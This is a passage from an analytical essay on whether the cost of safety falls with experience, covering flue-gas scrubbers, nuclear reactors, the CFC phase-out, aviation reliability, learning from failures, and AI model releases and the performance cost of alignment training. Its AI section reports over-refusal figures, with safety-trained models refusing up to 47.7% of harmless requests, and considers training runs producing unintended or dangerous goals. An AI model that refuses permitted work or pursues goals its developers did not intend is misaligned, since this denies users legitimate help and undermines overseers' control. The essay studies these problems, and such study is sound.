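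South Korea is the main counterexample. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that Korean costs fell by about half between the country's first reactors and those it began in the late 2000s, while the country settled on a standard design and built it repeatedly. They conclude that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive with time. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear power. Its *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls negative learning an extraordinary claim, because there is little evidence from other fields that people get worse at a task the more they do it. But costs can also rise because the product changes, as scrubbers did in the 1970s, even if nobody gets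 worse at making it.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the seven-country study had selected its data badly and that its measure of cost hid part of the problem. The study used overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. If a builder borrows at 8% and spends evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 23% to the overnight cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 53% if it takes ten. Comparing overnight costs therefore misses much of the cost of delays. Critics also doubt the Korean figures because they came from the industry itself.

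In 2012 and 2013 investigators in Korea found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts, including test results for safety-related cables, and the authorities shut down several reactors. The forgeries make it hard to be sure that safety stayed the same while costs fell, although they do not show that the savings came from cutting corners. The Korean record therefore supports the argument for standardisation less firmly than the French one, where costs fell within a series even though the whole programme grew more expensive.

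### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Within five years they had tightened this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996 in industrialised countries.

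The expected cost of cutting CFC use fell as the target became stricter. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost about $3.50 for each kilogram avoided. By 1993 its estimate for eliminating CFCs was below $2.50 per kilogram. Both figures are forecasts, so the drop is in what officials expected, not in measured costs. It is still surprising, because the second half of a pollutant usually costs more to remove than the first.

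Much of the improvement came from substitutes that engineers had to find only once for each use. Makers of spray cans switched to hydrocarbon propellants such as butane, which were cheap and already familiar. Electronics firms had used a CFC solvent to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. Some switched to water-based cleaners, and others to soldering materials that leave too little residue to need washing. The Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom spent about $1 million to eliminate the solvent and reported saving about $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal. The safety cost for that use was therefore negative, and it fell in one step rather than through many small refinements.

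Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners took more work. The main replacement, a hydrofluorocarbon called HFC-134a, did not mix with the usual lubricating oils, so manufacturers had to change the oils and adapt their compressors. Hydrofluorocarbons do not destroy ozone, but many, like CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to phase them down. Replacing CFCs was therefore cheap partly because the safety level covered only harm to the ozone layer.

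The CFC phase-out resembles Cotton-Barratt's error-correcting codes more than Wright's aircraft. Repetition helped spread the substitutes, and producers presumably got better at making them. But nobody learned how to do without CFCs by making more of them, and the largest savings appeared before alternatives had been in production for long. In 1988 there were too few data points to draw a learning curve.

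### Forecasts and outcomes

Safety rules often turn out cheaper than regulators expected, though not always because safety itself has become cheaper. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. But for rules from the two main American agencies in the study, forecasts of unit cost (the cost per tonne of pollution removed or per worker protected) were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too low about as often as too high.

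The difference arises because many rules achieved less than regulators had predicted. If an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tonnes of a pollutant at $10 a tonne, it forecasts a total of $1,000. If firms comply only partly and remove 70 tonnes at the same price, they spend $700. The rule cost 30% less than forecast only because firms removed less pollution, so looking at total spending alone can make poor compliance look like progress.

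Rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Forecasts of their unit costs were consistently too high, and Harrington and colleagues think unanticipated innovation was an important reason. Such rules let firms choose how to comply. After 1990, for example, American power companies could meet the national limit on sulphur dioxide by installing scrubbers, burning lower-sulphur coal or buying permits from other companies. The cost of reducing emissions could therefore fall even if the price of a scrubber did not.

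An overestimate also shows only that a forecast was wrong, perhaps because officials relied on cautious figures from industry. It does not establish that the cost fell with experience. Forecasts can also be too low. The developers of early scrubbers, who had a product to promote and no full-size plants to learn from, badly underestimated the cost of reliable operation. These results do not support a general rule that safety will be cheaper than people fear.

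### How the cases score

The table applies the four conditions to the three cases. The scores are judgements, and several depend on whether one looks at a single design or the whole industry.

| | Scrubbers | Nuclear reactors | Replacing CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Mostly, after the redesigns of the 1970s | Within some series, but seldom across a whole programme | No, because the solution was to replace the product |
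| Many units | Yes, hundreds | Few of each design | Not needed for the largest savings |
| Visible, traceable failures | Yes, through chimney measurements and breakdowns | Yes for routine faults, but severe accidents are rare | Yes, since firms could test substitutes quickly |
| Slowly changing threat | Yes | Yes for the physical hazard, though the rules changed | Yes |
| What happened to cost | Rose up to fivefold, then fell by roughly 11% per doubling | Rose in the United States and France, and fell within French series and, on disputed figures, in South Korea | Expected cost fell in a few steps |

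Scrubbers and reactors fit the conditions reasonably well, but anyone choosing three cases already knows their outcomes, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The cases also differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes. For example, reactors are larger than scrubbers, more tightly connected to the rest of the plant and more politically contentious. The best evidence on a single condition comes from the nuclear industry, where researchers could compare reactors of the same model with reactors of different models.

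Experience does not always make a safe product cheaper, since American reactors became more expensive even as their builders gained experience. A safety cost can also fall without a long run of repeated units, as it did in the CFC phase-out. None of the three cases tests the fourth condition, because the physical hazard, such as sulphur dioxide, stayed the same in each. In software security, by contrast, attackers change their methods in response to better defences.

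The literature these cases come from is also selective. Yeh and Rubin point out that a well-known survey of 100 studies of learning curves, which reported progress ratios between 60% and 94%, left out studies in which prices had risen. IEA GHG adds that authors often overlook or exclude cost increases early in a technology's commercial life. Someone who averages published curves will therefore expect costs to fall sooner and faster than they do.

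Some technologies are abandoned before they can produce an experience curve. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and cancelled the project in 1961. Among other unsolved problems, engineers had not found a way to shield the crew from the reactor without making the aircraft too heavy. Because no series of these aircraft was built, nobody can calculate a progress ratio for them, and a survey of safety costs will leave them out. Yeh and Rubin note that high early costs can shut a technology out of the market before later savings arrive. Supporters and opponents can then disagree about whether its costs would have fallen, with no data to settle the question. The industries that survive are those in which safety became affordable, or in which a government or a determined buyer paid for it until it did.

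## How much can be learned from failures, and from their absence?

The operators of a coal plant can check a scrubber by measuring what leaves the chimney. An airliner's safety can't be measured so directly, because a dangerous flaw may show up only once in many millions of flying hours. A flawed design and a sound one can therefore both go for years without a crash. Airliners have nevertheless become extraordinarily safe. Whether this came from testing and analysis or from studying accidents matters for any product whose worst failures are rare.

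### The march of nines

Judging by the accident record, the critical systems of a modern jetliner fail less than once in a billion hours. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that tests and calculations alone could not have made them that reliable. He calls a system 99.99% reliable if it fails at most once in 10,000 hours. To build one, engineers have to know what can happen to it in that time, including unusual weather, unexpected corrosion and odd combinations of inputs. Each additional nine requires knowledge of events ten times rarer, and reaching a billion hours takes five more nines. Downer calls this the "march of nines". Tests and models leave out conditions that nobody thought to include, and the rarer the events that matter, the more likely it is that one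 of them is missing.

Aviation began near the bottom of this ladder. Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or roughly one for every million miles, according to Downer (2017), *Book Review*, a discussion of Carl Macrae's study of airline near misses. At 100 miles an hour, that is about one fatal accident every 10,000 hours.

According to Downer, manufacturers calculated and tested whatever they could, then spent decades investigating failures to learn what their tests and models had missed. They had to pay for research into accidents and close calls, and accept findings that they were at fault. They also had to delay or give up new materials and designs that promised a commercial advantage, because what they had learned applied to the aircraft they already knew.

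One such failure took place over Hawaii in April 1988, when an 18-foot length of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains why this astonished engineers. The aircraft's skin consisted of ten-inch panels with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. Engineers knew that tiny cracks form around rivets as metal ages. Based on laboratory work and decades of experience, they believed that no such crack could grow between inspections from an undetectable size to 40 inches, the most the design could tolerate. But on this aircraft, many tiny cracks along one row of rivets joined up almost at once.

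Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. He contrasts it with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which several trivial faults happen to coincide, as at Three Mile Island. The same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice, so investigators learn little from it. But a false belief about metal fatigue affects every aircraft designed on that belief, so the accident will probably recur until somebody corrects it. The correction then protects all of those aircraft. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to check their beliefs against. If he is right, each major redesign introduces new undiscovered errors.

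### What a clean record can show

Suppose failures occur at random with a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. To claim a rate below one in a billion hours with the same confidence, the engineer needs three billion hours without a failure.

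An illustrative fleet of 25,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 75 million hours a year in total. It would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or 40 years, to show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once per billion hours. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or 63 years. Even a system that averages one failure per billion hours has only a 5% chance of getting through the 40 years without one, so a system must be much safer than the standard to have a good chance of passing.

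The calculation also treats the 25,000 aircraft as copies of one design. A new model with 500 aircraft in service would need 2,000 years on its own. Its maker can shorten this only by arguing that the new model is similar enough to older ones for their record to count, and each design change weakens that argument.

Safer systems also leave investigators fewer failures to learn from. The same fleet would have 7,500 failures a year at a rate of one per 10,000 hours, but only about one every 13 years at a rate of one per billion hours.

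The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limit in another way in 1993. Someone who has no idea how reliable a system is might start by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After watching it run for t hours without a failure, they should expect it to run for another s hours without one with probability t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify 99% confidence in the next ten hours but only even odds on the next thousand. An engineer with other good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons and little from the failure-free run. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

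### Software and backups

Software faults are design mistakes rather than wear. They are present from the start but stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they found that the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

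Finding and repairing bugs improves software, but it doesn't remove this limit. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's chance of failing on a given input from 98% to less than 0.1%. On the trend they fitted, each remaining bug shows up about a quarter as often as the one before, so it takes about four times as long to find. The program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. In the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues, each improvement also takes longer to find than the last.

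Aircraft makers nevertheless have to satisfy regulators that a critical system fails no more than once in a billion hours. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that they do this largely through redundancy, which means giving the system a backup. If a component has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance of two both failing is one in 100 million, provided that the failures are independent. In 1982, however, ash from a volcano stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, a failure the industry had considered practically impossible. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer ran the same software, and the rocket lost both within milliseconds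 of each other.

Separate teams can write different versions of a program and let them vote on the answer. Butler and Finelli show why this doesn't establish that the system is safe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they share a weakness that makes them fail together once in ten million hours, the risk is a thousand times higher, yet a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. In the fleet of 25,000 aircraft, that weakness would cause seven or eight joint failures a year instead of less than one a century. An experiment by Knight and Leveson gives reason to worry about shared weaknesses, because 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

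Multiplying the failure rates of components can also miss the main cause of failure. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, a study of past launch failures, attributes most of them to faulty human interactions rather than unreliable components.

### The case for analysis

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give several engineering answers to this pessimism in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They were responding to Perrow, but much of their argument applies to Downer too. They accept that nobody can predict every accident in a complex system, but argue that nobody needs to. Engineers can rule out whole classes of accident by replacing a dangerous material or simplifying a design. They can also limit the harm from an accident without knowing its cause, just as lifeboats help passengers whatever made the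 ship sink. The paper argues that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time.

This is a good reply to the claim that disasters are inevitable. The replacement of CFCs supports it too, because once firms had stopped using a substance, they did not have to estimate how often it would cause harm. But a jetliner can't do without fuel, height and speed, and a regulator can't use this reply to estimate how often an aircraft will fail for reasons that the analysis missed.

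Some failure rates can be established without an impossible amount of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the necessary testing takes 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

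Calculation can also replace testing for some narrow properties. Broster, in the mailing-list post *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, tells fellow engineers that the probability of a program missing its deadline can be calculated reliably even when it is well below one in a billion per hour. In the same discussion, Kästner (2015) preferred to choose a predictable processor and prove that the program always finishes in time. Both methods apply to precisely defined events, so neither can establish a claim as broad as "the aircraft is safe". Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

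Another objection to Downer's emphasis on a stable design is that jetliners have changed a good deal. The Airbus A320 introduced digital flight controls to airline service in 1988, and most of the Boeing 787's fuselage is made of composite materials instead of aluminium. Aviation stayed very safe through both changes. Downer can reply that manufacturers introduced such changes slowly and kept much else the same. But he also says that regulators could never define exactly what counts as a "light modification" of an existing design. Without that definition, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his account.

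The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone hadn't fitted the bolts. Downer found this alarming because ordinary rules and inspections should catch missing bolts long before the march of nines begins. He thinks analysis and oversight are vital, but that they stop being enough well before reliability reaches a billion hours between failures.

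### Learning without accidents

In "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggest that organisations can learn from rare events by studying each one in more detail, and by also studying near misses and imagined or simulated events. They warn that a near miss is ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, one person may conclude that the airspace is dangerous and another that its safeguards work.

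American aviation collects such events through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is described in an article published by LSE. An independent unit at NASA runs the system, which receives thousands of reports a month. Pilots who report their own mistakes get immunity, and anyone can search the database. One crew reported that a last-minute runway change had forced them to descend too steeply, and that they could not reach the required altitude in time. The Federal Aviation Administration changed the approach procedure as a result.

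A backup turns many component failures into near misses. An aircraft with two engines, for example, can land on one. If each engine failed once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of twin-engine aircraft flying 75 million hours a year would have 1,500 engine failures a year to investigate. That is plenty to measure how often one engine fails and to find out why, but investigators would learn much less about events that stop both engines at once, such as flying through an ash cloud.

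Simulation nearly removes the limit on test hours. Ten thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete three billion simulated flying hours in 125 days. But before 1982, nobody building such a simulator would have included volcanic ash. More computing power adds hours only under the conditions the programmers included, so a run without failures supports a claim only about those conditions.

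Organisations also fail to learn from near misses. In 2002 insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the damage. A few months later, foam struck Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven of its crew. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Dulac and colleagues add that NASA had known about the foam problem for two decades and had tried to fix it without success. A run of successful landings had made the problem look tolerable.

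### Do organisations learn more from failure?

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied this question in 2010 using data on more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business's summary, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, 79% and 12% would remain after two years. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

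These figures may partly reflect the method used. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that predict each outcome from two running totals, one of past successes and one of past failures. If a rocket fails purely at random, the launches after its second failure, up to and including its third, all have a total of two past failures, while the total of past successes climbs until the sequence ends in a failure. The same pattern occurs between any two consecutive failures, so the method associates past successes with more failures and compensates by associating past failures with fewer. In simulated data where no learning took place, it produced a statistically significant effect about half the time or more, whereas a sound test would do so one time in twenty.

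The paper also tests the usual method on American liver transplants, where it found apparent learning from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. A method without the flaw, applied to more than 111,000 transplants, found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a death within a day of surgery slightly raised the risk for the centre's next patient. Surgeons may still learn in ways that take longer to show. The results don't refute Madsen and Desai, whose model differed in some respects, but they make that study's exact percentages hard to rely on.

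The launch industry's overall record is not encouraging either. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate of orbital launches above 5% and reports no significant improvement in fifty years. Individual organisations may still have learned a great deal, if newcomers with untried rockets kept pushing the average failure rate back up.

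Failing often does not guarantee improvement. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed repeated attempts to win research grants, build companies and carry out terrorist attacks. People and groups that eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those that never did, and their first attempts were about as good. But the later attempts of those that succeeded improved and followed one another more quickly. In the model they use to explain this, each attempt has many parts, and whoever makes it can either redo a part or reuse the best version from the last few attempts. Those who look back over too few attempts keep losing good versions and stop improving. Once they look back over more than a threshold number of attempts, improvement follows a power law like Wright's, and looking back further does not make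 it faster.

### What makes a failure informative

Five properties decide how much anyone can learn from a failure.

- Somebody notices it. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration criticised a backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control because it was so rarely used that it could fail silently, as Downer reports. The aircraft might then fly for long periods with no protection against a second failure.
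- Investigators can attribute it to a cause that somebody can fix. They could do this for the cracks in the Aloha aircraft. A chance combination of small faults gives them much less to correct.
- The people who know about it report it. Most of the nurses interviewed for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* said that they never reported near misses to their group, though some warned colleagues through a messaging app. Blame is one likely reason for such silence. Amy Edmondson, whose work *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes, asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that 70% to 90% were treated as if they did.
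- It is survivable, in the sense that enough people and institutions remain to investigate it and apply the lesson. A plane crash can kill everyone on board and still meet this condition, but a catastrophe that ended the whole industry, or everyone in it, would not.
- It is representative, so that what went wrong in one system, under one set of conditions, could also go wrong in the systems people will use next.

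Few events have all five. A crash is hard to overlook, but it may destroy the evidence of its cause, and a safe industry has very few crashes. Near misses are more common and do little harm, but people have to recognise them and be willing to report them. A simulated failure leaves a complete record and hurts nobody, but it may not resemble anything that happens in service.

Representativeness is also the property most at risk when a design is new. Even if an airline reports every incident and traces every cause, its records will be of limited use to the maker of a different kind of aircraft. The difficulty is greater between industries. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Rational Accidents*, Downer's book on jetliners, the practices that make jetliners safe are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people have been led to believe. A reactor builder can copy aviation's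 reporting rules but lacks a record comparable to the billions of hours that similar aircraft have already flown.

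## Does AI keep a design still for long enough?

AI developers can build a long safety record much faster than airlines can, since every copy of a model is identical and a popular model answers a vast number of queries. But that record covers only one model, which the developer may replace within a few months. How much experience AI companies are gaining therefore depends on whether one counts queries or models.

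### Queries, releases and training runs

A training run produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network, first so that the model predicts text and then so that it behaves as people want. The developer tests the finished model, releases it and runs many copies to answer queries. Each stage has its own safety costs.

| Unit | Typical safety costs | What repetition can teach |
|---|---|---|
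| Training run | Preparing safety examples, training on them, and any ability the model loses as a result | How a training method shapes behaviour and goals |
| Release | Tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, outside evaluators, published reports | Which tests find real problems |
| Query | Filters and monitors that check requests and answers, and harmless requests that the model refuses | Which faults are common in use |

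Suppose a model answers 100 million queries a day. A fault that affects one query in a million then occurs 100 times a day, so the developer can collect hundreds of cases within a week. In 75 days the model answers 7.5 billion queries. If nobody recorded a particular fault in that time, the same 3/n rule that applies to aircraft would support the claim that it affects fewer than one query in 2.5 billion, provided somebody would have noticed it.

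Developers can learn much less from those 7.5 billion queries about how training shapes a model's goals. If a training run produces a goal that the developer didn't intend, every copy of the resulting model has that goal. More queries may help the developer detect it in that model, but they can't establish how often the training method produces unintended goals. To find that out, the developer has to repeat the training, and the runs that produce the most capable models are expensive and few. Researchers can repeat training cheaply on small models, and much of what they know about alignment comes from such experiments. The developers of early scrubbers also relied on small trials, then found that full-size plants corroded.

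### How quickly models replace one another

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of language model capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen some of these leads.

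GPT-4 and its successors make 18 leaders in a little over three years, or just over four doublings. Suppose each came from a separate training run, which is generous because some were variants of one another, and somebody verified that none had a dangerous goal. At the 95% confidence level that engineers use for aircraft, training could still produce such goals in up to about 15% of runs.

Leads pass between competing companies, so release dates are a better guide to how often any one company changes its own design. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by Epoch AI's dates the next three versions followed at intervals of 111, 73 and 70 days. Opus 4.8 came 42 days after that. Anthropic's Fable models have come at a similar pace. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced Fable 5.1 in September, and the company's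 *Announcements* page dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, and the company published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. In between, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and two smaller GPT-6 models.

A new release isn't always a new design. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* claims that the company trained these smaller models with methods similar to Astra's and that they share its advances in alignment. If so, they resemble the second car model at the plant that Levitt and colleagues studied. Some of the experience from building the first car didn't carry over to the second, but the second soon caught up. As the earlier redesign calculation showed, the share of experience that survives each change matters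 more than the number of changes.

Replacing models quickly also spreads one-time costs over fewer days. If a developer spends $10 million on safety for a training run and keeps the model in service for a year, the cost is about $27,000 a day. If it replaces the model after 75 days, the cost is about $133,000 a day. The developer can avoid much of this expense by reusing safety data and tests, but only if they still suit the new model.

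### Stronger models need more protection

A new model may need more safeguards because it can do more harm. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous abilities whose top two levels are High and Critical. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The Critical rating therefore adds costs to the training run, where developers have the fewest repetitions to learn from.

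The ratings have kept rising since. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that rates High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

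If a misused answer from the new model can do ten times as much damage as one from the old model, misuse must be ten times rarer to keep the expected damage the same.

Longer tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in one step out of 10,000. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the risk per request is 0.01%. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. If a job takes an agent 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful mistake rises to about 10%. Getting the risk per job back to 0.01% would require a mistake rate of about one in ten million steps, unless something else catches the mistakes.

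The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 offers some evidence in the other direction. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that the new model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards were as robust as its predecessor's. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* adds that the new version produced about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks. If both claims are right, Anthropic more than halved one drawback of its safeguards in about two months without making them less robust.

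Practice alone is unlikely to explain such a fast improvement, because on an 80% curve, cumulative use would have to grow about twelvefold to remove 55% of the cost. Engineers more likely redesigned the filters, perhaps using records of past mistakes. The safety level may also have changed, because it depends on how hard attackers try and on what the model could help them do without the filters.

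The price of capability fell in the same release, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Price isn't the same as cost, but if cost also fell by 20%, any safety expense that fell by less became a larger share of the total.

### What alignment training has cost in performance

The methods used to build AI models have changed less than the frequent releases suggest. Leading models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces an error. Developers still use people's preferences to shape how a model behaves.

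*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

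The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Alignment training therefore made the model better at following instructions, but it also made it worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the model's original text-prediction training, and the contractors liked the result just as much.

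Later researchers tried other remedies, such as blending a model's parameters from before and after alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this blending worked especially well in one comparison but still left a slight loss of performance.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first large reasoning model, o1. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them by rewarding correct solutions to problems, such as those in mathematics. This new stage of training disturbed the safety that earlier stages had produced.

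In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model other researchers had built from an ordinary language model. They put 1,000 harmful questions to each version and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful. To measure reasoning, they averaged scores on three science and mathematics tests. They also tried two ways to restore safety, each using 1,000 examples. One paired harmful questions with immediate refusals. The other used examples from the SafeChain collection, which included long chains of reasoning before the refusals.

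| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Immediate refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but they reduced its performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain preserved most of the gain but left the model nearly twice as likely to give harmful answers as it had been at the start. The extra training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the sacrifice for safety was in performance.

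The effects of SafeChain's safety examples also depended on the model, even among three models that shared a common ancestor. The examples lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science test by only one point, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had generated them. They lowered the score of a third model, LIMO32B, by eight points and didn't reduce its harmful answers at all.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Commercial developers may combine the two, so their models may not show the same loss. The paper's measure of harm is also crude, since one of its examples of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word.

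Reasoning doesn't generally make models less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 language models under attack and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It also warns that further training, and training a small model to imitate a larger one, may systematically weaken safety. So the damage Huang and colleagues measured may come less from reasoning itself than from further training that didn't protect what the model had already learned.

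Other researchers soon looked for ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train safety and reasoning together and correct each adjustment that would improve one but worsen the other.

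Let g_s be the direction of adjustment that improves safety fastest and g_r the one that improves reasoning fastest. If the two point partly in opposite directions, their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, and a step along g_s makes reasoning worse. The method removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, a model with only two parameters might have g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected direction is (0, 2). The correction removes the part of the safety adjustment that would have harmed reasoning and keeps the rest, which doesn't affect reasoning. This protection is exact only for infinitely small steps, and the losses from real steps can add up.

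On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. An earlier method, STAR-1, had raised safety only to 82.8 and lowered the second average by 4 points. One of the five tests has 30 questions, and a single answer on it moves the average by about 0.7, so the 0.7-point drop could be chance. But the score on one of the coding tests fell much further, from 39.8 to 33.7.

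Sun and colleagues found that safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model refused 4.7% of them and the safety-trained version 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22.3%, but safety on two of the tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. Judging by its matching safety scores, the model whose reasoning average barely changed is the one that refused 47.7%. A developer who wanted fewer refusals would need to know how well the version with extra training reasons before concluding that the tax had disappeared.

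Even so, researchers invented a better method that made the same model safer than STAR-1 did, with less loss of reasoning. Part of the method wasn't new, since mixing reasoning problems into safety training is close to what Ouyang and colleagues had done with text prediction. Without those problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2 to 4 points lower on two of the tests. Turning off the correction to g_s lowered its scores by 1 to 2 points.

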